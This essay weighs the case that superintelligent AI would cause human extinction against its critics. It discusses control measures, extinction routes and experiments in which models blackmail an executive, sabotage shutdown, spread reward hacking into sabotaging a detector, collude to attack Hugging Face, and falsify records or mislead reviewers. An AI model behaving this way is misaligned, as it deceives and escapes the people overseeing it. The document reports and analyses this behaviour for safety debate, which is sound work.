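Engineers usually make machines safe by building them, seeing how they fail and fixing the faults. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence would allow only one try. At first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, but later it would succeed at either if it tried. Developers can test their methods only on the weak AI, but the methods have to work on the strong one.

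Kraus explains that they compare this with three engineering problems. A fault in a space probe may appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reaction can run out of control faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to withstand an attacker who looks for the one case the defenders missed, and here the attacker could be the AI.

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp division between before and after. They point to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off or control like a tool, but which couldn't easily take over the world either. They expect AIs to go through a similar stage, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others, while people find and correct problems. They argue that OpenAI's models became much better at following instructions between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, observed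 faults and patched them.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about people who try to enslave dragons. In the story, how fast the dragons grow up matters little, because once they are mature they will act together to kill their keepers. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether raising them slowly would make them safer.

However gradually AI improves, there would have to be a first time when one AI, or many acting together, could defeat humanity, and no earlier test can fully reproduce that situation. But gradual progress would make the last safe test more similar to it. If a slightly weaker AI has behaved well in thousands of difficult situations, that is normally good evidence that its successor will too.

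An AI's good behavior is poor evidence if the AI is scheming and behaves well only because it can't yet win. The Microsoft example doesn't help here, because nobody has seen what Microsoft would do if it could take over the world. Microsoft also consists of people, who need other people to live.

But an AI at the intermediate stage might not be able to wait. Its developers could retrain or replace it before it became strong enough to win, so if it had dangerous goals, it might act early and fail publicly. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would save anyone, because an AI clumsy enough to get caught isn't the one that could kill everybody. That is true, but people could still learn from the clumsy AI's failure.

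The one-try premise explains why a failure would be fatal, but doesn't show that failure is likely. Engineers couldn't test the Viking 1 lander on Mars, yet it landed safely in 1976, on the first American attempt, and worked for six years. The claim that failure is nearly certain has to rest on the difficulty of alignment, which is still disputed.

### What nobody has settled

Kraus reduces the disagreement to three questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI.

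Yudkowsky and Soares point out that machines could think thousands of times faster than people and copy themselves in minutes, which would help an AI overpower humanity. Kraus replies that intelligence isn't the same as power. The fictional AI in their book gets past a series of obstacles, and he thinks people could strengthen each one. For example, companies could protect their models better against theft, and cheap language models could read a stronger AI's memory and messages for signs of malice.

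Kraus also finds the story's world implausibly passive. In the story, developers do no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI rules, and nobody suspects an AI of starting a plague that lasts for years. He thinks visible accidents and job losses might alarm people enough to change policy, and weaker AIs might help researchers align stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity responds badly to shocks, and that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust. Kraus thinks it is hard to rule out an AI that is useful enough for the research and still safe.

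### Premises that make the route irrelevant

If all the premises in this table are true, the outcome doesn't depend on which weapon or plan the AI chooses. If one is false, how the claim weakens depends on which premise it is.

| Premise | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| The AI's goals always give it a use for more resources | It might stop expanding while people still have room to live |
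| It gives living people too little weight to spare them | People might survive, though perhaps without any power |
| It no longer needs human work | It has a reason to keep people alive, at least for a time |
| It can defeat people and any rival AIs that protect them | The result depends on how the conflict goes, so the route matters again |
| Safety methods that worked on weaker AIs fail on it | A careful developer could succeed, so it matters who builds it |

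The premise about defeating people is most like the chess example, in which a spectator can predict the winner without knowing the moves. But it covers only who would win a conflict. Whether winning would lead the AI to kill everyone depends on the premises about resources and about how much weight the AI gives to people, and whether those premises hold depends on what training puts into the AI.

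## Must someone show step by step how everyone would die?

Critics who doubt Yudkowsky and Soares's premises want to know which weapon or plan a superintelligence would use. Eric Xing told CNN, in a story carried by Scripps News, that appealing to an unfathomable superintelligence is "handwaving", which is fine in conversation and perhaps in a debate. He said legislation requires a chain of physical evidence with measurable consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor make a political case for a similar demand in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, arguing that a government owes people an explanation when it limits their freedom, especially when the limits are burdensome.

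Xing is doubtful mostly because knowing how to do something is not the same as being able to do it. He compared making a dangerous virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole model collapse. If such work were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too. Information about chemical weapons is already public, but attacks are rare, which he credits to laws and policing that control the supply of materials. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and plenty of money, but its 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people, far fewer than its leaders had hoped.

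Thomas Larsen told CNN that an AI might not have to do the laboratory work itself. Scientists already ask AI models which experiments to run, and he finds it easy to imagine a much smarter system tricking a scientist into doing the work. That would explain who does the work, but it doesn't make the work more likely to succeed or explain how an outbreak would kill everyone.

Heidy Khlaaf pointed to the barriers around nuclear weapons. Nuclear facilities are "air-gapped", meaning their controls aren't connected to the public internet, and engineers build them to much stricter standards than ordinary software. The computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, reached them only because somebody carried it in on a USB drive. Her example also shows the limits of an air gap, since the worm did get in. An attacker has to go through a person to cross an air gap, so how well it protects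 against a very persuasive AI depends on the people inside.

Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who sits on a board of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, said that very few AI people know anything about nuclear weapons or worry about them. He agrees that AI makes some existing dangers worse, including nuclear war, but thinks the danger lies in the weapons. The RAND Corporation, which worked on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, found that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in the command systems. According to Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, RAND added that this could change if governments bring AI models into the decision chain, or if the models gain access without permission.

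### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

That finding comes from "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence", which RAND published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He, an engineer and a mathematician started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove this by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, and they asked whether an AI could cause it, not whether one would try.

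Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. The resulting fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

The team considered a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors out of 8.3 billion, a disease would have to kill more than 99.9999%. The team thought someone could probably design an attack nearly that lethal. The main barrier they identified is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too.

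Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone either, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. But the much more potent greenhouse gases that Vermeer's team considered could leave nowhere habitable. The practical obstacle is that an AI would have to get factories to make enormous quantities of these gases while evading international monitoring.

The study is therefore less reassuring than its reputation. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe such a threat, and ended up describing at least one route that would be physically sufficient. What reassured them was how hard it would be to carry out. Vermeer lists four things an AI would need:

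1. an objective of causing extinction;
2. control of the key physical systems, such as weapons launchers or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing for long enough;
4. the ability to carry on without people, since it would have to act again after society began to collapse.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. But Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

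Vermeer has since sounded more dismissive. In September 2026, the Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) quoted him as saying that predictions of AI extinction are "better understood as prophecies", because each relies on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. The columnist adds that RAND thought extinction should probably be ruled out. That goes further than Vermeer's own article, where he says it is "not absurd" to think AI could one day kill everyone.

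The RAND study is also a limited guide to what an AI might do by itself. Axios distinguishes people using a powerful AI as a weapon from people losing control of it. RAND's pandemic scenario is mainly an example of the first danger because, according to Gulf News, humans oversee and carry out the attack.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the first item on Vermeer's list, because the AI they fear would kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else. Vermeer says none of his team's scenarios could happen by accident. That is convincing for a disease, which would have to reach every remote village, but less convincing for industry that makes the whole planet too hot to live on, because the heat would kill people wherever they were. RAND's three routes don't cover that case. But an AI would first have to build the industry, so the side-effect scenario also depends on a long series of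 physical steps.

### Why a catastrophe is not yet an extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki ask for the most demanding step-by-step account, running from a hazardous AI process to humanity's failure to survive or recover. In what they call a pathway-and-barrier approach, an analyst asks what could cause each step and what could prevent it. The barriers include alignment, testing, containment, government oversight, emergency intervention and, finally, people's capacity to survive and rebuild.

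Their treatment of recovery shows why the last step matters so much. In their notation, adapted here to extinction alone,

P(extinction by way of a catastrophe) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q)

Q is the chance that humanity avoids extinction, given that the catastrophe happens. If Q is 99%, extinction by this route is a hundredth as likely as the catastrophe. The equation is true by definition, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate Q or the chance of the catastrophe. They also allow a separate term for permanent disasters that happen without such a catastrophe. Anyone who argues only that AI will cause a terrible disaster has said nothing about Q. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument requires Q to be close to zero if a superintelligence causes the disaster.

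Low values of Q need a strong argument. A scholarly review, *Extinction of the human species*, explains that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the many environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. People would also have to fail to understand the threat and respond in time. But according to the review, some possible catastrophes are currently too large to avoid or defend against.

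Marcus (2026) argues most forcefully for a step-by-step account in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. Even if machines were superintelligent and trying to take over, and nobody could unplug them, he says someone would still have to explain how motive and intelligence would lead to the annihilation of the whole species. He says he has never seen anyone in the doom camp do this with sophistication. He thinks they underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works.

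History gives him some support. The Aztecs, whom Yudkowsky and Soares cite as a people facing weapons they didn't understand, lost their empire to Spanish soldiers, smallpox and Spain's many local allies. Yet more than a million and a half people in Mexico still speak Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language. Conquest, even by an enemy with better technology, need not lead to extinction. But the Spaniards wanted workers and taxpayers, and a superintelligence might have no use for either.

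A better reply is that people have survived past disasters, such as epidemics and volcanic winters, partly because those disasters ended. A superintelligence that caused one catastrophe would still be there afterwards. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* similarly argues that an AI in permanent control would not need to hurry, because it would have billions of years to carry out its plans. An isolated community might survive a pandemic by closing its borders for two years, but that wouldn't protect it from an AI with unlimited time.

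This reply weakens any barrier to extinction that consists of people surviving a single attack. Vermeer's fourth requirement already reflects it, since he expects an AI to need follow-up actions. But the reply assumes that the AI has taken permanent control and can run without human help, and both assumptions need an argument. The Observatory also cites past genocides as evidence that killing a population is easy for whoever holds power. Those genocides depended on many human participants, who didn't expect to be killed themselves. An AI without machines to replace such people would have to keep them deceived until very late in the process.

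### Sable and the trouble with examples

Yudkowsky and Soares do describe one complete chain of events. Part of their book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that escapes its developers' control, spreads copies of itself, acquires money and recruits human helpers. It releases a plague, but it still needs people, so many survive and come to depend on AI and robots. Sable uses up the world they live in only once it has technology of its own. The story gives an answer to Vermeer's fourth requirement, because Sable doesn't kill the survivors until it can manage without them.

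The story of the AI Sable in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies isn't a forecast. On the book's website, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that a longer book would have explored several scenarios, and that stories can be compelling in ways that "dry reason cannot". Where they could, they gave Sable more than one option, to suggest that the ending didn't depend on which one it chose.

A story like this can show that a complete route to extinction is conceivable, but not that it is likely. Even as an illustration, it has not convinced Marcus, who considers the book the best attempt he has seen but finds its account of extinction weak. Kraus's complaint that the story's developers and governments are implausibly passive is more useful because it identifies barriers to extinction that the story removes without much argument.

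Advocates who name a specific route to extinction invite objections to its details, but those who decline to name one look evasive. In the CNN story, Soares mentioned robots that could build factories and then more robots. The reporter replied that Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own schedule for selling humanoid robots, let alone robots that make one another. When Soares and others treat the details as beside the point, Xing calls it handwaving. Coxon faced the same problem when he wrote that specific scenarios are difficult to convey.

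One way to judge a rebuttal is by how many routes to extinction it blocks. The delay to Musk's robots affects a timetable and perhaps one scenario. An AI's dependence on human workers matters much more, because it affects every plan in which an AI kills everyone and keeps operating. A critic who shows that this dependence will last has answered many scenarios at once, including those nobody has described.

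Advocates can likewise defend a step without saying which weapon an AI would use. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for "a separate empirical or theoretical argument" for each transition, and a theoretical argument can be quite general. For example, someone could argue that machines will be able to do all the physical work an AI needs, without predicting which factory they will take over first. This demand is reasonable and much weaker than asking for an exact sequence of events, but "the AI would think of something" doesn't meet it.

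Critics also rely on general arguments. Vermeer's team began with the idea that people are too adaptable and too dispersed for an AI to kill them all. This is a prediction that somebody would survive, and nobody should expect Vermeer to say who or where. He notes that human societies have survived natural plagues. That record is real, but it includes no case of an opponent more intelligent than people.

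### What the barriers show about today's AI

Looking for routes works best when analysts know what a system can do. Sienicki and Sienicki suggest examining its capability and autonomy, what it has access to, how long it can persist and how well it can plan. Developers can at least partly test these in an existing model, and the results come closer to the measurable evidence Xing wants than any story does. Failing to find a route is then informative, because the analyst isn't guessing at the system's abilities.

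There is little disagreement about present systems. Business Today describes an MIT Technology Review discussion in which one contributor saw no realistic pathway, based on today's capabilities, by which AI could kill everyone. Another was more cautious, because some developments that people once dismissed as speculative have become more plausible. Both could be right, since the first was judging current systems and the second was thinking about where they are heading.

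The Los Angeles Times column draws the broader conclusion that AI does nothing entirely on its own and that people should worry about its human handlers. It notes that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safeguards that would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. That is a good reason to blame OpenAI and to think that such safeguards help. But people can cause an accident, such as a dam failure, without being able to stop it once it starts.

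Barriers can also weaken, so findings about them can go out of date. In a separate paper, RAND warns that if general-purpose AI is combined with robots that move and handle objects well, millions of robots could be "a software update away" from embodying an AI adversary. It says existing engineering practices could reduce the risk if people applied them properly. If such robots become common, an AI could more easily meet Vermeer's fourth requirement, and his team's 2025 conclusions would need to be reassessed. The nuclear finding would also need to be reassessed if governments give AI a larger part in launch decisions.

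Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures make sense even to someone who thinks superintelligence will never exist, because they also protect people from one another. They would do less against a method of extinction that wasn't on RAND's list.

### Weapons nobody has invented

Soares made that point when asked about nuclear weapons. He said the worry is "the sort of AI that does not need to take our nukes" because it can start from almost nothing and make its own, or something more advanced. If he is right, the air gaps Khlaaf points to would protect existing weapons but would not stop an AI from building new ones.

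Even a superintelligence might need substantial resources to kill everyone. When Szilard and Einstein wrote to Roosevelt, physicists already understood the basic idea of a chain reaction. The United States still needed more than 100,000 workers to turn it into a bomb, and most of the money went on plants to produce the material, not on designing the weapon. A superintelligence might find a way that takes fewer resources. But if it had to build anything comparable, it would need land, power and equipment, and people might notice.

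A list of known weapons can't rule out unknown ones. Someone in 1900 who listed every known way to destroy a city would have included fire and artillery and would probably have concluded that no single bomb could do it, which was no longer true by 1945. Even a careful study like RAND's has the same limitation when applied to technology far beyond today's. Nuclear engineers also face this completeness problem.

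Yet most imagined weapons are never built. In the 1930s Britain's Air Ministry offered £1,000 to anybody who could kill a sheep at 100 yards with a "death ray". Nobody collected the money. In 1935 the engineers Robert Watson-Watt and Arnold Wilkins worked out that a radio death ray would need far too much power, but that radio waves bouncing off an aircraft could reveal where it was. The inquiry led to radar, a defence rather than the weapon the ministry had asked about. A fairly short calculation was enough to show that it would have been wrong to assume science would produce the ray.

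An appeal to unknown technology needs supporting evidence, because otherwise it could be used to defend any prediction. One kind is evidence that physics allows the technology. Living cells, for instance, prove that microscopic machines can copy themselves using ordinary materials, so nobody can dismiss artificial ones as physically impossible. The other kind, which is harder to find, is evidence that an AI could get the technology from its present position before people stopped it.

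Recent claims of scientific discoveries by AI help only a little. The Los Angeles Times column describes disputes over two of them, OpenAI's claim to have solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and Anthropic's claim that Claude discovered a new enzyme system. In both cases, researchers said they had been using the company's AI in their own work on the same subject. OpenAI denied plagiarism but couldn't rule out that data derived from their use had helped improve its models, while Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude on users' transcripts. Even if the AIs deserve full credit, a proof and an enzyme are a long way from a new industrial technology, and mathematicians can check a proof without building anything.

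The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that any intelligent system is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can get only by observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass people. He says his argument requires nothing more complicated. That may be enough to expect a superintelligence, but someone who expects it to invent an unstoppable weapon also has to account for the experiments it would need. A better scientist can learn more from each experiment and so needs fewer, but nobody knows how few a superintelligence would need or how long it could keep them secret.

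## Can the claim be tested before a superintelligence exists?

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, wants people who predict extinction to meet the ordinary standard for scientific claims. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she told CNN, in a story that Scripps News carried. Taken literally, that standard would be hard for anyone in this dispute to meet, since nobody has proved or disproved that a superintelligence would be safe.

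Barnett and colleagues make a narrower complaint that is harder to answer. They agree that asking Yudkowsky and Soares to produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence would be unreasonable. But they argue that a prediction about future systems is credible only if it follows from a theory with evidence behind it. They write that a theory of AI training that makes no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable". The main chapter on misalignment in Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains a dialogue between two aliens and vignettes about an imaginary AI company but, by Barnett and colleagues' reading, almost no experimental results. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is about gradient descent, which developers use every day, so it ought to have some implications for existing models.

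### Popper and Bayes

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in 1934 that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out something people could observe. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight passing close to the Sun would bend by about 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), twice as much as Newton's theory suggested. British astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919, and a clear result near Newton's figure would have counted heavily against Einstein's theory. Popper contrasted this with psychoanalysis. A follower of Freud could explain equally well why one man drowned a child and another died saving one, so neither man's behaviour could count against the theory.

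Popper didn't think that unfalsifiable claims were false or meaningless. Philosophers argued that matter consists of atoms more than two thousand years before anyone could test the idea, and they turned out to be right. But they had no good way to find out, so they would have been wrong to claim near certainty.

Claims about probability are also hard to falsify. No single observation contradicts the claim that extinction is 90% likely under certain conditions. The Bayesian approach handles such claims better, because it compares how probable each theory made the evidence. It also penalises vagueness. Suppose an experiment has ten possible results. One theory gives 70% to a particular result and divides the remaining 30% equally among the others, while a vaguer theory gives 10% to each. If the favoured result occurs, the odds shift sevenfold towards the first theory. If any other result occurs,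 they shift only threefold towards the vaguer one.

Bayesian reasoning also prevents people from counting only the evidence they like. If *H* is a theory and *E* is a possible observation, then

P(*H*) = P(*H* | *E*) × P(*E*) + P(*H* | not *E*) × P(not *E*)

Someone's confidence in a claim before a test has to equal their average confidence after it, weighted by the chance of each result. So if misbehaviour by current models would make Yudkowsky and Soares more confident, good behaviour has to make them less confident.

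The two changes in confidence needn't be the same size, though. Suppose an onlooker gives *H* a 50% chance and thinks that serious misbehaviour this year has a 10% chance if *H* is true and a 2% chance if it isn't. Seeing misbehaviour would raise the onlooker's confidence in *H* to about 83%, while a year without any would lower it only to about 48%. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore treat a serious incident as strong evidence for *H* and friendly behaviour as weak evidence against it, provided they expected incidents to be rare, but they can't consistently say that friendly behaviour is no evidence at all.

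### A test nobody should run

The conditional claim is falsifiable in principle, since someone could build a superintelligence with current methods and see whether people survive. But if the claim is true, the experiment would kill everyone, so the only result anyone could report is that the claim is false. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that nobody should test the hypothesis directly unless they are already confident it is false.

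People accept in other fields that some catastrophes can't be tested directly. Scientists study whether smoke from a nuclear war would cause a global famine by using climate models, which they can check against smaller events. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, for example, climate scientists correctly predicted that the haze would cool the world by about half a degree Celsius.

Defenders of the extinction claim have a good reason not to run the decisive test, but that doesn't excuse them from offering smaller ones. People who can predict a distant outcome can usually predict something that happens on the way. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth in ten years can say where telescopes will see it next month. Some chemical reactions are exceptions, because their final products are easier to predict than the short-lived substances that form along the way. But chemists can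 predict those products because they have tested their theory on thousands of other reactions.

### A risk that science might not see

If the experiment is too dangerous, perhaps a mathematical model could replace it. Kovarik and colleagues examined this possibility for the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. They call this the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It is weak because it covers only the result of unlimited optimisation, not how much optimisation would be enough to kill everyone.

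They explain their method with a story about a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket straight at the Moon and expects it to land there. Bob says it will miss, because the Moon will have moved by the time the rocket arrives. A model can leave out a great deal and still help settle their argument, but the Moon in the model has to move. Otherwise the model will always show the rocket reaching the Moon, whether or not Alice is right.

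Kovarik and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the argument for extinction. To be informative, a model has to meet four conditions:

1. What people care about, such as being alive or happy, must depend on more basic facts in the model. A model in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" leaves out the difficulty of specifying those things.
2. The AI must be able to change or dismantle almost anything.
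3. The model must allow an outcome that represents human extinction.
4. The AI must have at least one way around restrictions, such as acting through other agents, copying itself, tampering with whatever restrains it, or doing something its designers didn't foresee.

The model must also be a genuine attempt to represent reality. If researchers want a rigorous proof, a team of outstanding experts must be able to find a near-best strategy for each goal and show that no other strategy does much better.

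Familiar environments fail different conditions. Kovarik and colleagues imagine a copy of the Earth inside the shooting game *Doom*, with real people controlling the characters and talking to one another. An AI could persuade those people to act for it, but it couldn't take the scenery apart for materials. The real world meets every condition except the one about proof. Experts can exactly solve simple Markov decision processes, the kind of model Turner and colleagues used for their theorem about power, but a model with three rooms contains no people and nothing an AI could dismantle.

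Each condition makes a model more complicated, so a model that meets them all may be impossible to solve. Experiments with increasingly powerful AI could provide evidence, but if the risk is real, they would also increase it. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the risk is real.

They don't prove that a simple enough model can't exist, and their conclusion doesn't favour either side. If nobody can work out what extreme optimisation would do, a company can't show that its superintelligence would be safe, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't show that it would be lethal, which is a serious problem for people who claim to be nearly certain.

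Kovarik and colleagues also suggest dividing the question into smaller problems that researchers can study separately. One is whether current training methods give models goals that their developers didn't intend, which researchers can investigate now without building anything that could kill everyone.

### Blackmail, shutdown and cheating

In 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, in which Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In one scenario, a model managing a company's e-mail read messages showing that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In a version with no threat of replacement and no conflict over goals, the models hardly ever tried blackmail.

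Lynch and colleagues had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves, and they knew of no similar case in real use. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being tested. This difference makes the experiment harder to dismiss as play-acting. It also means that tests may understate the danger, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

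Omohundro's 2008 argument about self-preservation gave reason to expect some resistance to replacement. Someone who thought developers had already trained models to be reliably decent would probably not have expected rates above 90%, even in a contrived scenario. The result therefore somewhat favours Yudkowsky and Soares, though it can't show how often models would behave this way when they have better options.

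Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test. While solving easy mathematics problems, models received a warning that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When instructed to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. When they told the models explicitly that the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the sabotage stopped. Palisade later found that several newer models sometimes interfered with shutdown even when instructed not to.

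A model may block its shutdown only because it can't finish its work if it is shut down, like the robot sent to fetch coffee. But Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that a clearer instruction fixed much of the problem, as they would expect if it were an ordinary fault.

The most informative experiment studied reward hacking, or getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage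 the software in 12% of runs.

Ordinary safety training made this model behave well in chat-like conversations, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares warn about this kind of failure, in which training fixes little beyond what developers test. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found a surprisingly simple remedy. When they told the model during training that exploiting the flaws was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Barnett and colleagues would have expected researchers to find a remedy. The result therefore partly supports both sides, though it seems unlikely that either would have predicted this particular remedy.

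### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents misbehaved on a much larger scale without researchers having set out to provoke them. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in the exercises. It intended to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many found a way to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.)

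The agents seem to have joined the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. Some risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the group. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records they examined.

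Their investigation had limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information. The records were so long that the investigators relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse them. They also missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. Even so, their account is much more detailed than those most outsiders get of failures inside AI companies.

The cheating doesn't distinguish the two views very well. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training for success to produce systems that keep looking for a way past every obstacle. In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues named reward hacking as one of the most plausible future risks because it had already occurred in existing models.

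The agents' cooperation is more informative. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that AIs might work together against people's wishes, while Kraus hoped that imperfect alignment would be enough to prevent widespread collusion. In this case, hundreds of agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart organised themselves within days. A study summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* adds some experimental evidence in the same direction. It found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. Anyone who expected reward hacking to stay limited to single models tampering with single tests should have changed their mind.

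But the agents were trying to get a passing score on an exercise, which is very different from having a lasting goal that would lead an AI to take over the world. They were also discovered. If people keep discovering such incidents while they are still survivable, that would roughly match how Barnett and colleagues expect AI to become safer.

### Good behaviour and successful repairs

Experiments and incidents get attention because something went wrong, but Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI models every day, often in situations their training never covered and with tools that give the models new abilities. People rarely, if ever, catch a model plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model's friendliness is weak evidence, because developers trained it until it behaved that way.

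Barnett and colleagues answer by analogy that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. They are right that we shouldn't suspect a hidden motive just because one is possible. But we trust the coworker largely because we know a lot about people, including that very few poison their coworkers. We have no similar experience with minds that developers have rewarded millions of times for seeming friendly.

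Yudkowsky and Soares's theory also may not predict that today's models would hatch murderous plots. A model too weak to take over the world has little reason to try, and the two expect its odd drives to produce helpful behaviour in ordinary situations. Daily good behaviour is therefore evidence against the prediction that current models would be openly hostile, but it is much weaker evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

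Successful repairs are better evidence for the optimists. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to reduce ten known problems, including deception, power-seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, devised training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt took about half an hour of training, and the agents worked for up to 48 hours. The agents weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model.

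The researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

For example, a model that improves from 60% to 90% on a test of honesty has closed three-quarters of the gap. According to Anthropic, where much of the work took place, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap across the ten problems. For every problem, the top method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

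Their best methods also beat those of 28 human safety researchers, but the comparison wasn't equal because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

The improvements carried over to unseen tests, which supports Barnett and colleagues, since this shouldn't have happened if current methods merely taught models to pass particular tests. But Chen and colleagues also found that methods optimised on a single test did not generalise. The agents needed several different tests for each problem, much as the CoinRun agent needed to see the coin in different places.

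Yudkowsky and Soares worry about behaviour that nobody has measured, and they have never denied that developers can improve behaviour they know how to measure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't work for problems that are too new or too rare to have a test. Unfortunately, they also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is largely about what that kind of training does.

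The agents doing the repairs also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases an agent resubmitted the same model to get another chance at a higher score, but in eight an agent tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they warn that these agents weren't trying very hard to escape detection.

### What a "low" rating means

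Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which the company released three weeks later, on 22 September, also rates the risk as "low". A rating that changes with the evidence is at least partly testable, though nobody outside the company can say exactly what would change it again.

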